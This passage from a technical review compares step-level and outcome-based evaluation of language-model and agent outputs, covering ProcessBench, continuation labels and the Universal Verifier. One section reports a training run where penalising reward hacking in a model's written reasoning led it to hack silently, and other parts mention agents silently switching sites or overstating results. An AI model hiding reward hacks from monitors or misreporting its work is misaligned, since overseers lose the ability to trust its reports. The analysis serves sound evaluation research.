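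A process critic can avoid this limit by bringing in new evidence, such as a failed calculation or a source that contradicts the response. It doesn't need similar pairs to be labelled correctly, so it could in principle catch a systematic error that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO would learn. No study appears to have compared a process critic with either method on the same data, so it is unknown whether critics catch such errors in practice. Yeh and Li come closest, but their AI judge scores whole responses and they tested neither method. A fair comparison would need real evaluator errors that people had verified, because randomly flipped labels favour methods that rely on most labels being right.

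## Checking a response step by step

A step-level evaluator judges each step separately, so it has to look at every part of a response before approving it. This takes more computation, and the developer has to decide how to combine the step scores into a single label.

### From step scores to a preference label

The response must first be split into steps. Many evaluators start a new step at each blank line, which suits neatly formatted mathematics better than code. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (Kim, Wu et al., 2025) instead used a language model to insert the breaks. When a 72-billion-parameter step-level evaluator chose the best of eight responses to each problem, this change raised the average accuracy of the chosen responses from 48.2% to 49.9%.

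The evaluator then judges each step, given the problem and the steps before it. Developers train some evaluators to output a score directly. Kim and colleagues instead prompted reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before answering, to examine a step and then output 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't. If $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the model's raw scores for those two outputs, the score for step $k$ is

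$$s_k = \frac{e^{\ell_1}}{e^{\ell_0} + e^{\ell_1}}$$

A confident 1 gives a score near 1, and a hesitant one gives a score only a little above 0.5.

The simplest way to combine the scores is to take the lowest, since one invalid step can ruin an argument. Another is to average the log-odds, a rule called mean_logit:

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of steps, and $\sigma$ maps the average back into the range from 0 to 1, as it does in the KTO loss.

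The two rules can disagree about which response is better. Both responses to the fraction problem have three steps, and an evaluator might score them like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Minimum | Mean of log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (cancels the sixes) | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Response B (divides by 16) | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Response A's log-odds are 4.60, −1.39 and 4.60, which average 2.60. Response B's are 1.73, 1.39 and 2.20, which average 1.77. The response with the higher overall score is labelled as preferred, so the minimum favours B and the mean favours A. The evaluator correctly gives a low score to A's invalid cancellation of digits, but under the mean, the high scores for two trivial steps outweigh it, and A is preferred despite the invalid step.

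The minimum has the opposite weakness, because one mistaken low score can give a sound response a low overall score. Multiplying the scores has a related problem, because it favours shorter responses. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, while three steps that each score 0.90 have a product of 0.73.

The formula that Kim and colleagues printed for mean_logit omits the logarithm, probably by mistake, so it averages the plain odds, $s_k/(1-s_k)$. Odds are never negative, so every response would score at least 0.5, however bad its steps. A response with step scores of 0.999, 0.01 and 0.01 would get almost exactly 1, compared with 0.32 when the logarithm is included. Kim and colleagues credit the rule to Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024). That paper, *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, includes the logarithm and lists the average of plain odds as a separate rule. The name mean_logit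 also implies a logarithm, since "logit" means log-odds. Only the code could confirm which version the experiments used.

No rule is best for every evaluator. Kim and colleagues got better results with mean_logit than with the minimum for their prompted reasoning models, but for the trained 72-billion-parameter evaluator, switching from the minimum to mean_logit lowered accuracy from 48.2% to 43.8%.

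### The first comparisons with outcome feedback

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a natural-language task, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. For process feedback, they fine-tuned the model on human-written solutions. For outcome feedback, they gave the model five worked examples, had it write its own solutions, and repeatedly trained it on those with correct answers.

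At test time, each model wrote 96 solutions to a problem. The researchers chose one by a majority vote on the final answer or with the help of a reward model. People then checked the reasoning behind right answers:

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
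| Final answers | outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers but more bad reasoning. One model got the right answer to a problem about face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

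The last two rows are the closest to a comparison of evaluators, and their error rates hardly differ. Disagreement among the annotators alone could put either rate anywhere from below 1% to above 6%. The step-trained evaluator also started from the outcome-trained evaluator and had a small dataset of 1,560 solutions.

Uesato and colleagues found another reason for the similarity. The outcome-trained reward model's predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time did they match the final-answer labels it was trained on. They suspect that recognising a correct step is easier to learn than working out the answer. They also warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other areas, bad behaviour can improve the outcome score, as when an assistant manipulates a user into reporting satisfaction.

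Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), with a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps, from 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4, as positive, negative or neutral. They knew the right answer but had no reference solution, and for most of the dataset they stopped at the first bad step. An evaluator trained on these labels then chose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems from the MATH dataset. It picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time, clearly more often than an outcome-trained evaluator or a majority vote. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, the step-trained evaluator was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome-trained one and 61.3% for the majority vote.

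The two evaluators had learned from different solutions, so this wasn't a clean test of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large step-trained evaluator stood in for people. They trained small evaluators on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

- a label for each step, up to the first error
- one verdict on the whole solution, positive only if the large evaluator accepted every step
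- one verdict based on the final answer

Step labels worked best at every dataset size, and the verdict based on the steps beat the verdict based on the answer.

A preference label is most like the verdict based on the steps, because it records a single judgement however carefully the evaluator reached it. The experiment suggests that checking the steps makes that judgement more useful, but that reducing them to one verdict discards useful information about where the response went wrong. The theorem by Jia and colleagues implies that a learner could in principle recover some of that information from enough outcome labels.

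Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and the earlier ones to scale. In their data, a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and step labels did better as their number grew. They also estimate that labelling mostly wrong but convincing solutions, rather than a random selection, made the step labels 2.6 times as data-efficient. However, they judged the evaluators only by whether the chosen solutions had right answers, so a right answer reached through faulty reasoning counted as a success.

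Unlike these studies, Sun and colleagues trained a model on preference pairs, using DPO. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% on MATH when a step-level evaluator ranked the solutions in each pair and 31.2% when an outcome-trained evaluator did. The gap in a second comparison was only 1.2 points, and they describe the two kinds of evaluator as performing similarly. The step-level evaluator had learned from labels derived from final answers, which may explain why its advantage was so small.

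### Labels from people, models and continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so most developers look for a substitute. One is to ask a language model whether each step is correct. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes another that needs only the right final answer. A model completes the response several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many completions reach that answer. The label can be "soft", meaning the share of completions that succeed, or "hard", which typically marks the step correct if at least one does.

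Testing every step this way takes a lot of computation. Some pipelines use a binary search for the first error instead. They test a step in the middle of the response, then search the later steps if a continuation succeeds and the earlier steps if none does. A response with 16 steps needs about four tests rather than 16.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that continuations estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, whereas a step label should record whether the step itself is sound. For example, if a step cancels the sixes in 16/64, almost any model will then write that this leaves 1/4, so every continuation succeeds and the invalid step gets full marks. Conversely, a sound step can look wrong if the problem is too hard for the model to finish.

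Suppose a model completes a hard problem correctly 10% of the time after a sound step. The chance that eight continuations all fail, which gives the sound step a negative label, is $0.9^8$, or 43%. If the model also recovers from a certain faulty step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds, which gives the faulty step a positive label, is $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%. Running 32 continuations would reduce the first error to 3% but raise the second to 99.9%. Requiring more continuations to succeed for a positive label would make the second error less likely but the first more likely. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one success in eight to seven in eight, and performance fell as the threshold rose.

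Testing how well an evaluator checks individual steps requires solutions with trustworthy step labels. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 such solutions, mostly to competition-level mathematics problems. Experts looked for the first faulty step in each solution, and the researchers kept the solution only if three of up to five experts agreed, which meant discarding about 30%. An evaluator must identify the same first faulty step as the experts, or say that there is no error. The benchmark does not test later steps, because it is debatable whether a valid calculation that starts from a wrong number is correct.

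If an evaluator is right about a share $a$ of the faulty solutions and a share $b$ of the sound ones, its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

An evaluator that approves everything scores 0, as does one that finds fault with everything.

ProcessBench also shows that a solution can reach the right answer despite a faulty step. Among solutions with right answers, experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of those to GSM8K problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, the hardest set. The experts used a broad definition of error that could include a missing justification, and the solutions came from open-weight models that are now old.

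Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from each source. They tested it on ProcessBench and also had it choose the best of eight solutions:

| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench score | Right answers among chosen solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model's judgement | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
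| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The ranking of the evaluators reverses depending on the test. Human labels produced by far the best evaluator at finding errors, from the least data, but it was slightly the worst at picking right answers. None of the three beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues explain that an evaluator that marks down lucky answers loses credit when the test counts only final answers. The differences in the last column are small, which shows that evaluators can perform similarly even when the accuracy of their judgements differs greatly.

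Their remedy, a consensus filter, kept a solution only if the continuations and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 examples passed. An evaluator trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the language model's labels. The filter made training more efficient but didn't reduce labelling, because both methods had to label every example first. On this evidence, a developer who already has a good judging model gains little accuracy from adding continuations.

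Zhang and colleagues also used the filter to train the evaluators they released, which scored 73.5 on ProcessBench with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. An outcome-trained reward model the same size as the larger evaluator scored only 38.9, but it chose right answers almost as often (68.9% of the time, compared with 69.3%).

The 521 ProcessBench solutions that contain a faulty step but reach the right answer are the most relevant to preference labels, because outcome-only grading marks them all as correct. The larger released evaluator located the error in about 66% of them, and the smaller one in 56%. A 7-billion-parameter evaluator trained on human labels located it in 33%, and one trained on an older set of continuation labels in under 4%. Although that last evaluator scores every step, adding it to an answer checker would catch almost none of the errors the checker misses.

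Some step-level evaluators also behave like answer checkers because they often give their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer. Four of the evaluators that Zhang and colleagues examined did this in more than 40% of responses. If a developer uses the lowest step score as the overall score, the final step determines the overall score in all those cases.

The source of the labels also affects how step scores should be combined. A score learned from continuations predicts success and already takes the earlier steps into account, so multiplying these scores counts the same information repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that using only the last score worked best for these evaluators, while the minimum and the product worked better for those trained on judgements by people or models. Sun and colleagues had found a similar pattern. *SCAN* (2025) still uses continuation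 labels, but with a training method designed to tolerate their noise.

### One pass or one step at a time

A general-purpose model can also check steps without any step labels to learn from. Kim and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on ProcessBench. In one pass, the model read the whole solution and named the first error. In the step-by-step version, it made a separate check of each step. ProcessBench solutions have 7.6 steps on average, so the second method takes far more computation. For a fairer comparison, the researchers also ran the single pass eight times and took a majority vote:

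| Model | One pass | Vote of eight passes | Step by step | Step by step with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Checking each step was better every time, but much of the improvement over one pass came from the extra computation. For the second model, voting added 2.3 points and checking each step added 3.1. The smallest model benefited most. DMAPO's critic is about the same size and reads each response in one pass, so it might also find more errors if it worked step by step, at least in mathematics. But using a better model can matter more than improving the procedure. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 in a single pass.

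Kim and colleagues then compared process evaluation with outcome evaluation, in which the same reasoning model gives one verdict on the whole response. They counted a response as good if its final answer was right. Process evaluation had higher precision, meaning that more of the responses it accepted were good, but lower recall, because it accepted fewer of the good responses. A gate like DMAPO's would therefore produce fewer "desirable" examples, but a larger share of them would be good.

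Some of the lost recall comes from how Kim and colleagues measured it. They read 90 responses that had right answers but that the 7-billion-parameter process evaluator had rejected. In 44% of them, the step it flagged did contain an error. These rejections count as mistakes when judged against the final answer, but they are correct process-level labels. The other 56% were false alarms, still a high rate for a critic that can veto a response.

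Averaging the two kinds of score gave better results than using either alone:

$$s_{\text{final}} = 0.5\, s_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{process}}$$

If an evaluator gave both fraction responses the same outcome score because both answers are 1/4, the process score would decide the label. Kim and colleagues tested the average by choosing the best of eight responses on seven benchmarks of mathematics, science and code. A single response was right 38.2% of the time on average:

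| Evaluator | Outcome score | Process score | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 51.1% | 50.3% | 52.0% |

Process evaluation alone was slightly worse than outcome evaluation alone, despite making many more checks. Averaging the two gained 1.4 and 0.9 points over outcome evaluation alone. These gains are modest, since both are smaller than the standard deviation of 1.8 points that Kim and colleagues report from repeating the experiment with the larger evaluator. Averaging also requires both sets of checks, or about eleven model calls for a typical ten-step response.

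### Step-level evaluators outside mathematics

Kim and colleagues also tested their evaluators on exam questions in economics, engineering and law. Their larger evaluator reached 58.3% accuracy when it used the averaged score to choose among eight responses. The 72-billion-parameter step-level evaluator trained on mathematics reached 53.3%, even though it could choose among 64 responses, and the best outcome-trained evaluator reached 55.1%. On law questions answered by Llama 3.1 70B, however, both outcome-trained evaluators beat the averaged score. Every question had a definite answer, and the experiment didn't test the process score separately, so it is weak evidence that checking steps helps in these subjects.

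A shortage of training data is part of the difficulty. For *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 2.5 million examples for training evaluators, covering subjects from code and tool use to chat, but all the step-level examples were mathematical. Their larger evaluator, with 20 billion parameters, came close to GPT-5 on ProcessBench, but that result is weak evidence of whether it could find the first bad step in a legal argument.

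In the 2026 study of planning problems, step-level evaluators did much worse without planning examples in their training, which suggests that the problem persists. Most of the AI evaluators in the physics study also struggled without a reference answer, but they read each solution in one pass and might have done better checking it step by step.

Even better evaluators will disagree about what counts as an error. When the human and AI reviewers of the physics solutions both found a false step, they named the same one only about half the time. Physics problems at least have right answers, but with a letter or a piece of advice, reviewers may not agree on how to divide the text into steps, let alone on which step is the first wrong one. A software agent's work is easier to divide because each action can serve as a step.

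Researchers are also moving toward combining the two kinds of feedback. *ConsensusBench* (September 2026) adds process rewards to the outcome signal instead of using a separate training method for them. According to the paper, the closed models used to build its data could have introduced their own biases.

### When the steps are the model's own reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they respond, and developers read it to find out what a model is doing. A step-level evaluator could grade this reasoning as well as the steps in the response. Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision is inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. That argument is weaker if a model can change what it writes without changing what it does. Uesato and colleagues had already cautioned that written reasoning doesn't necessarily represent the model's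 internal reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The run was small and didn't contribute to any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

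During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning might therefore have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

If the total number of hacks also rose by 26%, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell by only about 10%. Hacking terminology fell by much more, 61%, so the model may have written about its hacks more briefly or in different words. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change, though the comparison covers only two runs. Google gives the case as an example of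 why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The same thing could happen with preference labels. If a process critic marks down every response whose reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, a model can get better labels by avoiding shortcuts or by not mentioning them. The critic would then have fewer mentions to find, so its hit rate would fall while its labels appeared to be improving the model.

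One way to reduce this pressure is to grade only the explanation that the model writes for the user. Kim and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B judge its own solutions to competition problems. The step-by-step check was always applied to the short summary that follows the reasoning. When the outcome score also came from the summary, the chosen solutions were right 66.7% of the time on AIME 2024 and 89.2% on AMC 2023. When it came from the full reasoning, they were right 73.3% and 88.0% of the time. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the gap there is two problems. Kim and colleagues used the scores to choose between solutions, not for training. In training, a penalty on the summary could still affect the reasoning, since the same model writes both.

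## Labelling the work of agents that act over many steps

The result of an agent's work depends partly on websites and software it doesn't control. An agent can therefore do everything right and fail, or ignore an instruction and still give the user what they wanted.

### One pair of runs, ranked two ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table at a particular restaurant through the booking site Resy, and gives it permission to complete the booking.

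In run A, the agent opens Resy and finds the right restaurant and time, but the site requires a login that the agent doesn't have. The agent reports the problem and stops.

Run B: The agent never tries Resy. It books the same table through OpenTable, a rival site, and doesn't mention the switch.

Rosset and colleagues assume that someone who mainly wants a table will accept a booking from another site, so Run B succeeds on outcome. But Run B loses process points because their list of agent errors includes silently switching away from the site the user named. Run A keeps full process credit because the agent couldn't control the login wall.

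| | Outcome label | Process label |
|---|---|---|
| Run A (blocked by a login wall) | failure | full credit |
| Run B (books by another route) | success | loses points |
| The pair | B preferred | A preferred |

Neither ranking is plainly wrong. The outcome label encourages the agent to get the table but discourages trying the site that the user asked for. The process label encourages following instructions and reporting problems honestly, but it favours a run that left the user without a table. A third run that tried Resy, reported the login wall and then booked through OpenTable would beat Run A on outcome and Run B on process, and would lose to neither on the other measure. A developer who can generate more runs may therefore be able to avoid the dilemma.

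If the user hadn't mentioned Resy, Run B would have done nothing wrong. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI judges of computer-using agents, calls failing a successful run for taking an unexpected route a "strict on path" error. Its own outcome labels depend on process as well as results. A run blocked by a login wall fails "even if the agent behaved logically", while a run that gives a correct answer without looking it up fails because of its process.

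### How the Universal Verifier scores a run

The Universal Verifier, a system by Rosset and colleagues, first has a model write a rubric, which lists criteria and the points for each. The model sees only the task at this stage. In early versions, a single model call both wrote and scored the rubric, and it tended to write criteria that the agent had already met.

Rubrics can also contain requirements that the user never set. One task was to find a concert on Eventbrite and then look up songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric gave points for ticket information and two sets of links, none of which the user had requested. The run scored 5 out of 9 with those three criteria and 5 out of 6 without them, enough to pass the threshold of 0.8. Rosset and colleagues estimate, anecdotally, that better rubrics produced about half of their improvement in agreement with people.

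The verifier next rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the rubric once from the agent's written actions and again with the screenshots, which take precedence over the agent's claims. In one run, this check caught an agent reporting a 6.2% improvement from a research paper whose abstract gave 2.8%. The checking takes many model calls; a run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65.

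The process score is the points earned divided by the points available:

$$r_{\text{process}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} e_i}{\sum_{i \in A} m_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the number of points earned on criterion $i$, $m_i$ is the maximum, and $A$ is the set of criteria that apply. In one example, the user wanted the price of a window seat on direct AirAsia flights between Singapore and Langkawi, or a note that there were no flights:

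| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Run the right flight search | 2 of 2 |
| Establish whether direct flights exist | 7 of 7 |
| Report the window-seat price, if they do | 1 of 4 |

Direct flights existed, so the score is 10/13, or 0.77, just below the threshold. If there had been no direct flights, the last criterion would not have applied and the score would have been 9/9. Counting it anyway would have lowered the score to 9/13, or 0.69, and the agent would have failed for not reporting a price that didn't exist.

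The score also depends on the weights. The rubric gives more points for checking that flights exist than for the price, which is what the user wanted to know. If those two weights were swapped and the agent still earned a quarter of the points for the price, it would score 0.60.

The verifier judges the outcome in a separate step. An agent loses no process points for a sold-out product or a login wall, but it does for choosing the wrong product or giving up after one attempt. The verifier also looks for unwanted side effects. One agent put a car part in the shopping cart when the user had only asked it to compare delivery times. Side effects like this usually make the outcome a failure but only reduce the process score.

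An agent shouldn't lose points twice for one early error. A user asked for the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. It lost points for the choice but not for the lookup, and the outcome was still a failure because the final answer was wrong.

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule for labelling the steps of agents that use tools. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it counts as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Suppose the boy-band task has three equally weighted parts: listing the members, choosing the longest surname and finding that member's net worth. An agent that chooses the wrong surname but correctly finds the net worth of the member it chose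 gets two parts right under Rosset and colleagues' rule, but only one under Fan and colleagues'. The second rule avoids rewarding work built on a mistake, but it also penalises early errors much more than late ones. Two runs that tie under one rule can therefore form a clear preference pair under the other.

### How closely the verifier matches people

Rosset and colleagues tested the Universal Verifier on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small web-browsing agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled 140 runs, and annotators managed by the company Browserbase labelled another 106. The researchers compared the verifier with the graders WebVoyager, which reads the screenshots and the final answer, and WebJudge, which reads selected screenshots and the list of actions. They also upgraded both graders to GPT-5.2, the model the verifier uses, to separate the effect of the verifier's design from that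 of a stronger model.

The table shows agreement on outcomes. A false success is a run that people judged a failure but the grader passed, and a missed success is the reverse. Each cell gives the result for the 140 runs and then for the 106:

| Grader | Model | Kappa | False successes | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 0.31 / 0.13 | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 / 0.36 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
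| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 / 0.26 | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 / 0.31 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 / 0.58 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The Universal Verifier's advantage comes partly from its stronger model, although Rosset and colleagues credit its design instead. On the 140 runs, the stronger model alone cut WebVoyager's false successes from 45% to 10%, most of the way to the Universal Verifier's 1%. But the upgraded graders also rejected many more good runs, and WebJudge's kappa on that set fell. The design mainly helped by reducing false successes further without rejecting so many good runs.

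The verifier's kappa with people was lower for process labels, at 0.59 on the 140 runs and 0.43 on the 106. The upgraded graders reached at most 0.34 and 0.40, but they produce only one verdict and were not designed to judge process.

The main outcome figures are probably too favourable. The lead developer refined the verifier over 32 experiments while measuring its agreement on the 140 runs, so those runs weren't a fresh test of it. The kappa of 0.58 on the other set compares the verifier with labels that annotators could revise after seeing its verdict. Kappa was 0.39 against their original, blind labels, and the verifier rejected 62% of the runs they had originally judged successful.

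The low rate of false successes still matters, because AI judges' usual mistake is to pass failed runs. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges for *OSReward* and found that two-thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks accepted as complete. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified 89.7% of the runs correctly, but only 69.7% of a harder subset that included many runs that had briefly fooled human annotators. Changing which screenshots the judges saw made little difference to accuracy, but removing the written record of the agent's thoughts and actions lowered it by 7.2 points. A judge that relies heavily on the agent's own account can easily miss a false claim of success.

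### How far people agree when they label blind

The Browserbase annotators labelled each run without seeing the verifier's scores, and 103 runs had labels from two people:

| Blind label | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, yes or no | 79.6% | 0.57 |
| Process, yes or no | 72.8% | 0.45 |
| Process score, at least 0.8 or not | 68.9% | 0.36 |

All three kappas fall below the commonly used minimum of 0.60. The annotators used the same rubric, so they disagreed about whether the agent had met the criteria, not just about which criteria mattered. Their process scores differed by 0.21 on average, enough to put two annotators on opposite sides of a threshold.

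With so few runs, each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so the gap between 0.57 and 0.45 could be due to chance. But the verifier also agreed with people less on process than on outcome in both sets. AI judges had similar trouble in *OSReward*, where the best judge scored 58.7% when rating whether the actions in a successful run had stayed within what the user asked for. The scale had two levels, so guessing would give 50%.

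Researchers often treat agreement between people as a ceiling for an AI evaluator, but it isn't a strict one. Suppose that each run has a true label, that the two labels are equally common, and that each annotator is right a share $a$ of the time, with independent errors. Then

$$\kappa_{\text{two people}} = (2a-1)^2 \qquad \kappa_{\text{person and truth}} = 2a-1$$

A kappa of 0.45 between two people would mean each is right about 84% of the time. A perfect evaluator would then have a kappa of 0.67 with either of them, well above their agreement with each other. For outcome labels, the same calculation gives an annotator accuracy of 88% and a kappa of 0.75 between a perfect evaluator and either annotator.

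Rosset and colleagues say that their verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. This is fair for process labels, where the two agreement scores are 0.43 and 0.45, but it means only that the verifier is about as good as one more annotator. Measuring agreement with a fallible annotator also makes improvements hard to detect. If a critic raised the true accuracy of process labels from 85% to 90%, agreement with an annotator who is right 84% of the time would rise by only 3.4 points, which a test on about 100 runs would probably miss.

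The larger problem is that there may be no true label. If one annotator thinks an agent should have tried a second website and another thinks one was enough, better measurement would not show that either is wrong. Process labels can still capture useful information that outcome labels miss, but this evidence does not show that they are more reliable in the sense that people agree on them more.

Agreement can be much higher under a stricter procedure. Fan and colleagues' annotators labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, and reached a kappa of 0.767. They had to pass a test first and followed the rule that an error carries forward. They also saw official solutions and suggested labels from three AI models. Their final labels matched each model's suggestions only 67% to 72% of the time, which suggests that they didn't just copy the suggestions, but seeing the same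 solutions and suggestions could still have raised their agreement.

Outcome labels also benefit from a clear procedure. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators marked each item of a fixed rubric as pass or fail. Their agreement on whether the agent had fully completed the task ranged from a kappa of 0.77 to 0.88.

But annotators can agree just because their rule settled a debatable question in advance. Those trained on Fan and colleagues' rule would agree that the boy-band agent's final lookup was wrong, while those trained on Rosset and colleagues' rule would agree that it was fine. Each group could have a high kappa even though the two groups gave opposite labels.

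Counting good steps can also reward giving up. Fan and colleagues found that the smallest of their five agents completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it stopped early on hard tasks instead of making further mistakes.

Microsoft already uses process scores to select training data. *Fara-1.5* (Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of web agents trained on runs by a GPT-5.4 agent. A run on a live website enters the training data only if the Universal Verifier gives it a process score of at least 0.8, the same threshold that produced the lowest agreement between people. The run must also pass checks on efficiency and on whether the agent asked for permission when it should have.

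On one benchmark, 79.6% of the GPT-5.4 agent's runs succeeded on process but only 57.4% on outcome, so at least 28% of the runs that succeeded on process failed on outcome. The training tasks may differ from the benchmark, and some of those failures would still be good examples of how to handle a blocked site. But Awadallah and colleagues prefer to use simulated websites where they can, and compare the site's database before and after the run. They report that this outcome check produces less label noise than the Universal Verifier.

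### Finding the step that caused a failure

A developer may also want to know which step made a run fail, so that training can discourage that step. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whole responses and found that they also got better at locating the first error, though the improvement was smaller for agents than in mathematics. The paper's explanation is that an agent may fail because it didn't do something, such as gather enough evidence, in which case no single step is clearly wrong.

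He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, argue that researchers often confuse three levels of process evaluation: what the agent will do next (the action level), how uncertain the result is (the task level), and whether a particular action changed the result (the step level). They studied 499 runs in which a coding agent had to find the files that needed changing to fix a reported problem.

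The agent's actions were fairly predictable, and it mostly followed up on what it had just seen. When it turned to a file it hadn't visited before, a predictor that used only the file paths in the latest tool output included the right file in its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a predictor based on how the files depend on one another.

To measure the effect of individual steps, He and colleagues restarted runs from 190 points across 38 tasks and let the agent continue eight times from each. If $v_t$ is the average result of continuing after step $t$, the step's contribution is

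$$\Delta_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$$

For example, if continuations from just before a step find 50% of the right files on average and continuations from just after it find 70%, the step contributed 20 percentage points. Over a whole run, the contributions add up to the final result minus the result expected at the start.

No step had a detectable effect. Of the 190 estimated effects, 5.3% were statistically significant before correcting for the number of tests, about what chance alone would produce, and none were significant afterwards. The task explained 64% of the differences in how much results varied between continuations, compared with about 20% in shuffled data. The position of the step and the type of tool explained almost none.

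Eight continuations give only a rough estimate. If each either succeeded or failed, with even odds, the standard error of a step's contribution would be 25 percentage points. He and colleagues used the share of right files found, which can vary less, but they could still have missed moderate effects. They describe the result as a limit on what anyone can measure on a practical budget, not as proof that steps have no effect. Noisy step labels can be useful in bulk even when no single label is trustworthy, as the evaluators trained on continuations in mathematics show.

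An action can be easy to predict without causing the failure that follows it. Suppose a search returns three files and the agent predictably opens the first, which is irrelevant. If the agent finds the right file equally often when restarted before or after that step, opening the wrong file made no difference, even though an evaluator might well blame it for the failure. The description of the problem may have been too vague.

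Which step an AI judge blames also depends on how much of the run it sees. He et al. kept the judge and its instructions the same and varied only whether it could see what happened after the step it was judging. When it could see the later steps, the judge placed the blame later in 59 of 70 runs. Across all 70, the blame moved later by an average of 54% of the run's length. Two other judge models showed the same tendency on a smaller set.

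When the judge could see the whole run, 90% of the steps it blamed had opened or revealed one of the right files, compared with 41% of all steps, so it wasn't choosing at random. He and colleagues conclude that it was picking out relevant steps rather than causes. The shift alone doesn't prove that the later choices were worse, because some errors become obvious only from their consequences, and there was no verified answer to compare the choices with. The study covers only the search for files, and results may differ for other coding work.

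These results are a bigger problem for labels that attribute a failure to one step than for labels that rank whole runs. The Universal Verifier's process score records whether the agent met each criterion, and doesn't depend on which step caused a failure. If task difficulty matters as much as He and colleagues found, preference pairs have a further advantage, because both runs in a pair attempt the same task. Single labels of the kind KTO uses may mark competent work on a very hard task as undesirable and careless work on an easy one as desirable.

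## Checking the evaluator's own reasons

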